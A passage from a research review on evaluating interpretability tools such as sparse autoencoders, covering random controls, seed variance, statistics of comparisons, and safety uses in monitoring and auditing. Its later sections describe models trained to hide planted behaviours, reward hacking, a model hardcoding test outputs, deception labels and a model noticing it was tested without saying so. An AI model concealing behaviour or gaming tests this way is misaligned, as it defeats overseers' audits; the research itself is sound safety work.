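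Trained SAEs usually beat controls with a fully frozen part, so the evidence does not support the broad claim that SAEs do not beat random baselines. But the margin is often small compared with the absolute scores that papers report. An autointerpretability score of 0.90 is less impressive when a heavily restricted SAE gets 0.87 or 0.88. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* therefore recommends training all three controls alongside any new design, with the same data and several seeds, and reporting the gap for each metric separately.

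The gap between trained SAEs and random controls also depends on how demanding the test is. Makelov and colleagues had already tried an SAE with a frozen decoder on their editing task, and it did significantly worse than the trained ones. Their edits could change only a few latents, while RAVEL learns which of an SAE's many latents to transfer. Many imprecise directions together may produce an edit that a few cannot. If so, limiting the number of latents would help RAVEL separate trained SAEs from random controls.

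## Choice of model, layer, data and random seed

RAVEL separated trained SAEs from random controls much better at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B than at layer 19. Two researchers who each tested a different one of these layers could have reached opposite conclusions about the same method. Most comparisons cover one or two layers of a few small models, and many train each method only once.

### A few small models

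| Study | Models | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and colleagues (SAEBench) | Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-160M | One each |
| Van der Ben and colleagues (judge scores) | Pythia-160M, Apertus-8B | One each |
| Wu and colleagues (AxBench) | Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B | Two each |
| Jørgensen and Hansen (steering) | Gemma-2-9B | Two |
| Kantamneni and colleagues (probing) | Gemma-2-9B | One in the main tests |
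| Mueller and colleagues (MIB circuits) | GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B | All |
| *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* | Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-160M, Qwen3-8B | One each, near the middle |

The largest model in the table has nine billion parameters. Leading developers rarely publish the size of their models, but the largest version of Meta's open Llama 3.1 had 405 billion parameters in 2024, about 45 times as many. The models in the table learned mostly by predicting text, and some were then trained to follow instructions. Leading models also go through extensive reinforcement learning to reason at length and use tools. Qwen3 comes closest because its developers trained it to reason before answering, but the table's SAEs for Qwen3-8B were trained on web text.

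Researchers tend to use models that already have public SAEs. The collections that He and colleagues list cover Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE on GPT-4, but outsiders can't run their own methods on GPT-4's activations.

Results from one layer or component may not hold at another. In Qwen3-1.7B, He and colleagues found that SAEs on the residual stream preserved the model's predictions well in the first two layers, much worse in the next few, and then gradually better with depth. In Qwen3-4B, SAEs on the MLP outputs of the middle layers explained noticeably less variance than SAEs on the residual stream.

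### Different seeds, different latents

An SAE's random seed sets its starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their seed to see how much it affects the result. The order of latents is arbitrary, so they paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They did this separately for the encoder weights and the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both.

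Two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on Pythia-160M with different random seeds, shared only 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Model size may not explain the difference, because the larger model also had larger SAEs, and on Pythia increasing the number of latents lowered the overlap by itself. Adding more seeds increased the share of latents with a counterpart only slowly. With nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each still had no counterpart in any of the others.

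Some of the unshared latents had good descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, with a detection score of 0.865. Its closest partner in the other SAE responded to fragments inside words. A researcher who trained only the second SAE might have concluded that the model had no feature for these country names.

Changing the seed can change an SAE's latents without changing its average scores. Braun and colleagues called their training robust to the seed after comparing two seeds at three layers, although their end-to-end SAEs learned quite different latents from different seeds. Public collections may also use only one seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in its Gemma 2 collection, Gemma Scope, started from the same seed, so testing many of these SAEs is little help in measuring how results vary between seeds.

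### Consistency as a metric

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should routinely report how well an SAE's latents reproduce across seeds. Their score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which SynthSAEBench uses to compare latents with true features, applied to two SAEs instead:

consistency = (1/n) Σ |cos(dᵢ, d′ᵢ)|

Here dᵢ is a latent's direction in the first SAE, d′ᵢ is its partner's direction in the second, and n is the number of pairs. The best TopK SAEs on layer 8 of Pythia-160M reached an average similarity of 0.80. This average isn't directly comparable to the 42% figure because the two measure different things. For example, if half the pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and half had 0.65, the average would be 0.80, but only half the pairs would pass a threshold of 0.7.

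The SAEs of Song and colleagues had half as many latents as those of Paulo and Belrose and were probably more consistent, since 83% of the pairs in one comparison had a similarity above 0.58. But Song and colleagues chose each design's settings by the consistency score, so their score of 0.80 shows what tuning for consistency can achieve. Rare latents were less consistent than average. Those that fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens had a mean similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent group.

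The ranking of SAE designs by consistency differs between studies. Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent than standard ReLU ones, while Paulo and Belrose found the reverse. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, also found ReLU more consistent. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and called a latent stable if a similar one appeared in at least 95% of the other runs. At an L0 of about 60, 81% of ReLU latents were stable, compared with 52% of TopK latents, but the ReLU SAE explained less variance (0.833 against 0.892). The studies used different models, settings and measures of consistency. Song and colleagues used an average that gives a low score to an SAE with many rarely active latents, and their ReLU SAE had many such latents.

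Consistency across seeds measures reliability, and it can be a poor guide to validity. In one artificial test by Song and colleagues, SAEs had 160 latents for 80 true features. The learned directions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true ones, but only 0.77 to each other across seeds, because each run used its spare latents differently. Runs with too low an L0 could also all learn the same mixtures of features, which would give high consistency but low validity.

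Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that some latents change between seeds because several features may lie in a small subspace, such as a plane, which many different sets of directions can describe. Unstable latents from different seeds did cover similar subspaces. Ablating them did little damage to the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. More training reduced the instability, but about 8% of latents were still unstable after ten billion tokens.

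The stability measure passed a test that autointerpretability scores failed. On a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, but many latents still got high detection scores.

### How training data changes the result

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, an October 2026 study, compares SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, loss recovered at 5 million tokens was already within 0.01 of the full-data value, but only 2% of latents matched the full-data SAE under Paulo and Belrose's matching rule. The share of latents that matched rose to 17% at 25 million tokens and 29% at 50 million.

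Even these figures may be higher than they would be with different seeds. In two of the three matched pairs the paper prints as examples, the two latents have the same position in their dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same random weights.

The paper's detailed results show whether Matryoshka SAEs, which lead on Gemma-2-2B, also lead on Qwen3-8B, a larger model from another family. All the SAEs in the table have about 65,000 latents.

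| Score | L0 | BatchTopK, 5M tokens | Matryoshka, 5M | BatchTopK, 500M | Matryoshka, 500M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCR, 20 latents | about 86 | 0.282 | 0.290 | 0.180 | 0.372 |
| SCR, 20 latents | about 172 | 0.273 | 0.334 | −0.012 | 0.323 |
| Probing, one latent | about 86 | 0.703 | 0.662 | 0.669 | 0.705 |
| Probing, one latent | about 172 | 0.738 | 0.716 | 0.646 | 0.689 |

Matryoshka wins every row with 500 million tokens, as it did on Gemma, but BatchTopK wins both probing rows with 5 million. The probing gaps are close to the minimum reliable difference found on Gemma, and each entry comes from one training run, so the reversal is only suggestive. The large SCR gaps at 500 million tokens are better evidence that Matryoshka's advantage extends beyond Gemma.

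### Earlier trouble with seeds and tasks

Reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding good actions, had similar problems in the 2010s. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues ran one algorithm ten times on a simulated running robot, with the same settings but different seeds. They split the runs into two groups of five and found a statistically significant difference between the groups' averages (p = 0.0016). According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), none of the papers that Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used more than five seeds.

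They also compared four algorithms on four simulated robots. The last row below is calculated from their results.

| Robot | DDPG | ACKTR | TRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,037 | 3,888 | 1,255 | 3,043 |
| Hopper | 1,632 | 2,546 | 2,965 | 2,715 |
| Walker | 1,582 | 2,285 | 3,072 | 2,926 |
| Swimmer | 31 | 50 | 214 | 107 |
| Average | 2,071 | 2,192 | 1,876 | 2,198 |

TRPO scores highest on three of the four robots but has the lowest average, while PPO has the highest average without scoring highest on any robot. This happens because the robots' scores are on different scales, so the average depends mostly on HalfCheetah and very little on Swimmer.

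The choice of tasks can determine which model wins. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) used the scores of about 55 language models on the eight tasks of the SuperGLUE benchmark. Ranking the models on each of the 70 possible sets of four tasks produced six different top models. Larger benchmarks reduce the problem, but *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) still found a different winner from the full benchmark in about 20% to 25% of subsets of 10 to 15 tasks.

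In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues measured the sources of variation in results on five ordinary machine-learning tasks. Resampling the data caused the most variance. Changing the initial weights usually caused less than half as much, and repeating the hyperparameter search caused about as much as changing the weights. Running several seeds on one dataset with fixed hyperparameters therefore leaves out much of the uncertainty.

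They also explain why repeating only part of an experiment has limited value. If k runs each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, then

variance of their average = σ²/k + ((k − 1)/k) × ρσ²

The first term shrinks as k grows, but the second approaches ρσ². If ρ = 0.2, the average of 100 runs is only about as precise as the average of five independent ones. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend varying as many arbitrary choices as possible between runs, which lowers the correlation without adding runs.

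### Why prompts can't replace models

The same reasoning applies to prompts. Testing on ten thousand prompts gives a precise result for Gemma-2-2B, but it doesn't provide ten thousand independent pieces of evidence about language models, because every measurement depends on the same weights, the same training data and any peculiarity of the model that happens to suit one method.

A claim about methods in general therefore needs several models. Suppose that a study tests M models, trains each method with S seeds per model and uses P prompts per seed. The variance of the average difference between two methods is then

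σ²_model/M + σ²_seed/(M × S) + σ²_prompt/(M × S × P)

The three σ² terms, called variance components, measure how much the difference between the methods varies across models, seeds and prompts. The table uses invented standard deviations of 0.04 for models, 0.02 for seeds and 0.40 for prompts.

| Models | Seeds per model | Prompts per seed | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.045 |
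| 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.045 |
| 1 | 20 | 500 | 0.040 |
| 4 | 5 | 500 | 0.021 |
| 20 | 1 | 500 | 0.011 |

Using a hundred times as many prompts on one model adds almost no precision. The last three designs all need 20 training runs per method, but spreading the runs over more models gives a much more precise answer. A team that will only use one model can drop the first component, since it doesn't need to know about other models.

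A small example shows how the conclusion depends on the unit. Methods A and B have these invented scores on three models, with 1,000 prompts each:

| Model | A | B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.82 | 0.70 | +0.12 |
| Second | 0.71 | 0.74 | −0.03 |
| Third | 0.68 | 0.71 | −0.03 |
| Average | 0.737 | 0.717 | +0.02 |

A has the better average, but B wins on two of the three models. If the difference between the methods has a standard deviation of 0.40 across prompts, pooling all 3,000 prompts gives a standard error of 0.007, and A's lead looks significant. Counting each model as one observation gives a standard error of 0.05 and a 95% confidence interval from −0.20 to +0.24. Three models are too few to establish which method is better in general, but the results do show that the first model behaves differently, and finding out why might be more useful than picking the better method.

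Confidence intervals across models are rough guides, because real models rarely meet the assumptions of this calculation. Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B share a developer and much of their design, so they provide less evidence than two unrelated models would. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) adds that the available models are not a representative sample of possible ones, because developers built them for particular research or commercial purposes.

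The language model's seed matters too, but few developers other than Pythia's release versions of a model that differ only in seed. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) compared such versions of Pythia-14M and found that they learned to resolve ambiguous words in much the same way over training, but that their most important attention heads were in different layers. A comparison of interpretability methods at a fixed layer might therefore favour different methods depending on the model's seed.

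### Paired tests and many comparisons

Researchers can detect smaller differences between two methods with only a few models if they test both methods on each model and analyse the paired differences. Suppose A scores 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40 on three models, and B scores 0.77, 0.58 and 0.36. Scores vary so much between models that a test treating the two sets of scores as coming from separate groups of models would find no significant difference. But the paired differences are 0.03, 0.02 and 0.04, with a standard error of 0.006, and A's lead is significant in a paired t-test (p = 0.04). Pairing removes variation that affects both methods equally, but not the variation that arises when a model suits one method better, as the first model did in the earlier example.

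When a comparison uses only a few models, each extra one helps a lot because it reduces the number by which the standard error is multiplied to get a confidence interval. For a 95% interval, that multiplier is 12.7 with two models, 4.3 with three and 2.8 with five.

Bouthillier and colleagues also propose counting how often method A beats method B in paired runs. They call A better if its win rate is reliably above 50% and could plausibly exceed 75%. In their simulations, comparing single runs missed about 75% of real improvements, while this rule with 50 runs missed about 30%.

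Researchers can also correct for the false positives that come with testing many metrics and settings. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* reports 96 paired tests on Gemma-2-2B, 44 of them significant at the 5% level. If there were no real differences, about five would reach significance by chance. The strictest common correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. It accepts only p-values below 0.0005 here, and at most 16 of the 44 results pass.

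The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is milder and is designed to keep the expected share of false positives among the accepted results below 5%. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × rank/96. That p-value and all smaller ones count as significant, which here keeps 38 of the 44 results.

The 16 smallest p-values all come from ReLU SAEs, for which the study had 12 configurations to pair, compared with four for BatchTopK. The pairs are SAE configurations on one layer of one model, so even a tiny p-value is not evidence of whether the difference would appear on Qwen3-8B.

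## Tests on safety tasks

A good score on a proxy metric does not show whether a method helps with safety work. Researchers have also compared tools directly on two safety tasks, monitoring and auditing. In monitoring, a detector looks for harmful requests or deceptive answers while a model is in use. In auditing, an investigator tries to find out whether a model has a hidden behaviour, ideally before its release.

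### Rare events and false alarms

The events a monitor must detect are rarer than the positive examples in most probing benchmarks. Suppose a company handles a million conversations a day, of which 100 contain a request for help with a weapon. A detector with 99% recall flags 99 of them. If it also flags 1% of the harmless conversations, it raises about 10,000 false alarms a day, and only about one in a hundred flagged conversations contains a real request. To get one false alarm for each real request, the company needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.01%. Accuracy is useless here, because a detector that never flags anything is right 99.99% of the time.

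A more useful score is recall at a fixed, low false-alarm rate. The AUC, which many probing papers report, can rank detectors in the opposite order. In an invented example, detector A scores 60% of harmful texts above every harmless text but can't tell the other 40% from harmless ones. Detector B scores 5% of harmless texts above every harmful text and ranks all the other texts correctly.

| Detector | AUC | Recall at 0.1% false alarms | Recall at 10% false alarms |
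|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 60% | 64% |
| B | 0.95 | 0% | 100% |

B has a much better AUC, but the company could only use A, because B's advantage comes entirely from false-alarm rates too high for any review team to handle.

### DeepMind's probes for harmful intent

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs help detect harmful intent in users' prompts. They expected an SAE probe's small number of latents to help on unfamiliar prompts, just as Kantamneni and colleagues had expected it to help in difficult conditions.

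The training prompts came from one harmful and one harmless dataset. The team added jailbreaks (text meant to get a model to answer a request it would normally refuse) to some harmful prompts. It also made harmless prompts that looked harmful, for example by asking how many words a dangerous request contains. The out-of-distribution test used other datasets, two new jailbreaks and two new kinds of harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as requests to repeat the text in capitals. There were 4,046 training prompts and 3,850 out-of-distribution prompts. The main tests used layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B.

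An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single latent could fit even the training data well. Probes on several latents (about 20 according to the summary, about 5 according to the detailed results) were almost perfect on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had expected.

Part of the problem was that the SAE had lost information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, the probe's score fell by 0.002 on familiar test prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. A test on familiar prompts alone would have suggested that the reconstructions kept nearly everything the probe needed.

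The team put most of its extra effort into the SAEs, so lack of tuning does not explain the result. It retrained them on chats, fine-tuned existing ones on chats, restarted some of their latents, and added the probe's prompts to the training data. Fine-tuning closed about half the gap. SAEs with restarted latents could score lower than the team's earlier chat SAEs on autointerpretability, a proxy metric, yet they detected harmful intent better.

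The test was still unlikely to show an advantage, since a baseline AUC of 0.999 leaves almost no room for improvement. That AUC also doesn't prove that the linear probe would work as a monitor. If 0.1% of harmless prompts scored above every harmful one and the rest scored below, the AUC would still be 0.999, but recall would be zero at any false-alarm rate below 0.1%. The test set is too small to measure false-alarm rates much lower than that.

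SAEs also improved the linear probe's training data. While inspecting latents, Smith and colleagues noticed that one for question marks separated the two classes well, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. They removed several such differences before the main experiments. Otherwise, the linear probe might have learned them and done worse on unfamiliar prompts. They think they could have found such differences without SAEs, as Kantamneni and colleagues did with an ordinary probe.

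### What the team concluded, and the replies

The DeepMind team made basic research on SAEs a lower priority and speculated that the field had invested too much in them, but it still recommended them for exploring data and debugging strange behaviour. The team's reasons included the probing result and other groups' reports of weak results for SAEs in probing, steering and unlearning. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had also found that linear probes detected deceptive behaviour better than SAE probes. By December 2025, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to working directly on safety problems and measuring its progress empirically.

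Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, not whether SAEs represent concepts clearly or completely. Marks thought a fairer test would let a person read the latents and decide which ones the probe may use. One of the DeepMind researchers answered that harmful intent is a concept people need to detect, so the large gap counts against SAEs whatever its cause.

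Both points hold. Like the results of Kantamneni and colleagues, this result is better evidence about which tool to use when labelled examples exist than about whether SAE latents match the model's own concepts. Another commenter in the same discussion suggested testing the latents more directly by using them to predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse. If the model's concept of harm differs slightly from the dataset's, an SAE that captured the model's concept would do worse at labelling prompts but could do better at predicting refusals.

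Marks expects interpretability to be most valuable when nobody can collect examples that isolate the unwanted property. For example, a classifier of professions might rely on gender, and a researcher who recognises the gender latents can remove them without gender labels. But deleting gendered words from the text also worked well on that task. Marks accepted that the task was easier than he had thought, but he still considers the general argument sound.

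### Uncertain labels for deception

Deception detectors are harder to compare because researchers often can't tell which examples are deceptive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses on strategic deception, which means systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. Whether an answer is deceptive in this sense depends on the model's beliefs and goals, as well as on whether the answer is false.

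A model may give a false answer as a reflex rather than as part of a strategy. If developers train it to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice, it may have learned only to respond to the name. To tell a reflex from a strategy, researchers need further experiments that change what the user knows and check whether the model's behaviour changes too.

The model may also be playing a role. In one prompt from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model is a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents under the White House, and the President asks whether they are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a scene in which the agent snaps to attention. When Smith, Chughtai and Nanda asked the model who would write prompts like those in MASK, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher or a machine-learning engineer. MASK would label the reply dishonest, but the model may have been writing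 fiction for a reader who knew it was fiction.

Finally, a prompt can change what the model believes. After a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, the researchers found it very difficult to get the model to drop this identity, but with MASK prompts, telling it to stop role-playing almost always worked. They therefore think Gemini's claim to be Qwen is better described as a mistaken belief than a lie.

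Which detector scores better can depend on these labels. Suppose a benchmark labels 100 answers as deceptive, but 40 of them are role-play. Detector A flags all 100, and detector B flags only the 60 that are meant to mislead. Under the benchmark's labels, A has 100% recall and B has 60%. If role-play counts as honest, both have 100% recall, but A has 40 false alarms, so B is better.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda consider several ways around the problem and find none sufficient alone.

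- Researchers can take labels from the model's written reasoning. These are clear when the model writes that it intends to deceive, but they count all unwritten deception as honest. A detector that recognises only written plans could then get a perfect score.
- They can look for statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its intent. Such statements are easier to produce, but the labels still depend on the model's beliefs.
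- They can train a belief into the model, but then they have to check that the training worked, which raises the same difficulty.
- They can study agents, whose actions may contradict what they say. Current examples are probably closer to reflexes than to strategy.
- They can hope that a detector trained on simple cases generalises. It might, but no one can confirm this without reliable examples of strategic deception.

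A narrower target can still be useful. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports probes that detect reward hacking, which is gaming the score used to train or evaluate a model. An agent that edits the tests it is supposed to pass leaves a record that people can check. Success at detecting reward hacking would justify using the probes for that purpose, but it would be little evidence that they can detect a model hiding a long-term plan.

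### The 2025 auditing game

Auditors start without a label for the behaviour they are looking for. In an auditing game, researchers train a hidden behaviour into a model, and teams that don't know what it is try to find it. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with a model trained to exploit errors in its reward system and conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

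SAEs initially seemed to be among the best tools for this job, but Marks later described semantic search, which finds texts by meaning instead of exact words, as a good baseline in the game. He took this mainly as a sign that understanding training data without interpretability is easier than he had thought. On this reading, the baseline lowers the value of interpretability in general for the task, not just that of SAEs. The comparison matters most for auditors with access to the training data, which a company's own staff usually have and outsiders often lack.

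Four teams are too few to rank tools, and a team cannot repeat an audit once it knows the answer. Researchers have therefore replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can repeat an audit with one tool at a time.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues trained 14 behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. For each behaviour they trained four models, one for each combination of two ways of planting the behaviour and two ways of teaching the model to conceal it. They planted the behaviour using either chats that show it or documents that describe it. The weaker concealment training used only examples in which the model does not admit to the behaviour. The stronger training also penalised examples in which the model admits to it.

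The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one other tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each audit, which counted as a success if a language-model judge decided that any of them described the planted behaviour. Each combination of tool and target got 16 runs.

The most successful tools were black-box tools, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. With prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the target's answer. With user sampling, the target writes the user's message instead of its own. With text completion, the target continues plain text outside any chat. In the "scaffolded" versions, another model writes up to 100 varied inputs and the agent gets all the results at once.

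| Tool added to chat | Audits that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools, unscaffolded | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Scaffolding affected the results more than the choice among the three tools did. Comparing unscaffolded text completion with a carefully engineered white-box tool (one that reads or changes activations) would have mainly measured the difference in engineering.

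The five white-box tools were two kinds of steering, SAEs, the logit lens, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe activations in words. On document-trained models with weaker concealment training, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Honesty steering scored 11 points below chat alone on these models, so the other four tools must have averaged about 11 points above chat alone. On chat-trained models with weaker concealment training, the tools made almost no difference, and with stronger concealment training they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 points. Across all 56 models, the gains and losses roughly cancel.

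SAEs gave little benefit on average for any type of model, but they helped in one case that Sheshadri and colleagues describe in detail. The target model argued against AI regulation when asked about specific laws. The agent found this behavior in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with SAEs. Other tools helped more, with activation oracles reaching 14 runs and two of the scaffolded tools reaching 15.

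This target was one of 12 models the researchers had used to develop the tools and choose settings, including the filter for SAE latents. All 12 had weaker concealment training. The main results also seem to include them, since the published counts for single behaviours cover 64 runs, 16 on each of the four models. Some of the tools' lead over chat may therefore come from tuning on the test models. Tuning can't be the full explanation, because half of the 12 were chat-trained and white-box tools hardly helped on chat-trained models.

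### From useful evidence to a correct guess

Sheshadri and colleagues also scored each tool without the agent. In one test, a model read the tool's output and made ten guesses. In the other, a judge who knew the planted behaviour decided whether single outputs were strong evidence for it. Some tools that did well on these tests did not help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

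Agents often failed to use a tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without scaffolding, they never called it. Tools also distracted them. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas taken from Petri. Agents with the summaries found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone, but found a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. Honesty steering made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agents followed these false leads.

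The third explanation is that recognising evidence is easier than working out what it means. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. The SAE showed latents about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, a clue to the cheating. The agents responded by asking general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating.

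A tool's score in an audit therefore measures the tool and its user together. A more capable agent might make better use of SAE output, or it might find the behaviour by chatting and need no tool. Scores without an agent are still useful for deciding which tools to develop, because they take little compute, but AuditBench shows that they can't replace a full audit.

AuditBench also doesn't penalise false accusations. The agent is told that every target has a planted behaviour, and nine wrong guesses don't lower its score if the tenth is right. In a real audit, there may be nothing to find. A tool such as honesty steering, which produces admissions of faults that don't exist, might then look even worse. Adding models without a planted behaviour would show how often each tool leads to a false accusation.

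### Planted and natural behaviours

How researchers planted a behaviour strongly affected how easy it was to find. Across tools, audits succeeded 51.3% of the time on document-trained models with weaker concealment training, and 22.2% of the time on chat-trained models with stronger concealment training. Scaffolded text completion succeeded 86.6% and 82.6% of the time on the two types of document-trained model. Its overall rate was 58.0%, which implies a rate of only about 31% on the chat-trained models. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour may write similar text when asked to continue a plain document, so the tool works partly because of how the researchers planted the behaviour.

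The hardest group was chat-trained models with stronger concealment training. On these models, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points. With 224 runs per tool and a success rate near 22%, the standard error of such a difference from run-to-run variation is about 4 points, so these results don't establish that any tool helps on these models.

A natural behaviour might be harder still to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's activations, whereas a behaviour that emerges over long training may be more diffuse. Some auditing methods also depend on fine-tuning. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compare each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning, and report that this helps an auditor find hidden behaviours. If a behaviour develops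 gradually during the main training, the auditor has no clean before-and-after pair of models to compare.

Using models with planted behaviours can also put some tools at an unfair disadvantage. AuditBench used public SAEs trained on the original Llama model, before the behaviours were planted, so their latents may not capture what the fine-tuning added. Errors in the training data can also affect the comparison. Early versions of some AuditBench models often continued their answers by writing the user's next message, because an average of about 11% of the examples in the datasets for the stronger concealment training had a user's turn where the model's answer should have been. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments. Otherwise, this artefact, which was unrelated to the hidden behaviours, might have changed some tools' scores.

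### Tools that developers now use

The black-box tools that lead on AuditBench depend on what a model writes, which developers expect to become less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) explains why Anthropic's team moved from trying to fully explain networks to work that could help safety within about 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. White-box tools could therefore overtake black-box tools without improving.

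Tools that translate activations into text have become especially important at Anthropic. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced one such tool, the natural language autoencoder. One language model describes an activation in text, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and, as with an SAE, does not directly reward true or readable explanations.

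During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model represented that it was being tested but did not mention it in its output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked these findings with other methods. On an automated auditing benchmark, agents with the tool did better than baselines and could succeed without the target's training data, which semantic search would need. These results are stronger evidence than a good reconstruction score. But the benchmark used only one misaligned model, and AuditBench shows how much the best tool can depend on the target's training.

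According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools of this type, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK's AI Security Institute is similarly cautious about monitoring in general, and its *Technical primer* (2026) describes the effectiveness and limits of many techniques as poorly understood. Production use shows that a developer finds a tool worth running, but without published recall and false-alarm rates, outsiders can't compare it with a linear probe or with a model that reads the conversation.

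## A protocol for comparing tools meant for safety work

A company choosing a monitor has no agreed procedure for comparing the candidates. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, observe that interpretability has grown without widely enforced standards for checking experiments. They cite two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same network behaviour. A third paper later showed that both were partly right and that their methods had made the results impossible to compare. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four families of methods, including SAEs and probes, on whether researchers can refute their claims, reproduce them and use them to make predictions. None clearly meets all three standards.

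In one partial standard, Barez and colleagues recommend five steps: define the scope and what counts as success, choose baselines, apply the method with varied seeds and settings, measure five qualities (among them stability and causal validity), and report all five along with the failures. These steps don't cover how much tuning each method may have, how large a gap between methods must be to count, or who should run the test. A fuller protocol has nine steps.

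| Step | Failure it prevents | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the decision | Winning on a metric that nobody needs | Proposal, though some checklists require a stated scope |
| 2. Fix the main metric and acceptable alternatives in advance | Picking the metric after seeing the results | Established in psychology, uncommon in machine learning |
| 3. Include strong baselines and random controls | Crediting a method for what a simpler or untrained one also does | Baselines established, random controls recommended but not routine |
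| 4. Declare tuning budgets and report scores against budget | Winning through extra tuning | Reporting settings established, scores against budget uncommon |
| 5. Tune on data apart from the test | Counting luck as quality | Established |
| 6. Vary models, seeds and pipeline choices | Mistaking a quirk of one run or model for a property of the method | Seeds established, the rest a proposal |
| 7. Compare gaps with the minimum reliable difference | Ranking methods by noise | Proposal |
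| 8. Report how often the ranking survives reasonable changes | Relying on a ranking that one arbitrary choice produced | Established in social science, a proposal for interpretability |
| 9. Have an outsider run the final test | Letting the method's author influence the result | Some benchmarks do this, a proposal for safety tools |

### Before the experiments

"Are SAEs better than probes?" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify the model, the kind of text, the property to detect or the acceptable rate of false alarms. A company could specify all four by asking which detector should screen conversations with its current model for weapon requests, given that its reviewers can read 20 false alarms a day.

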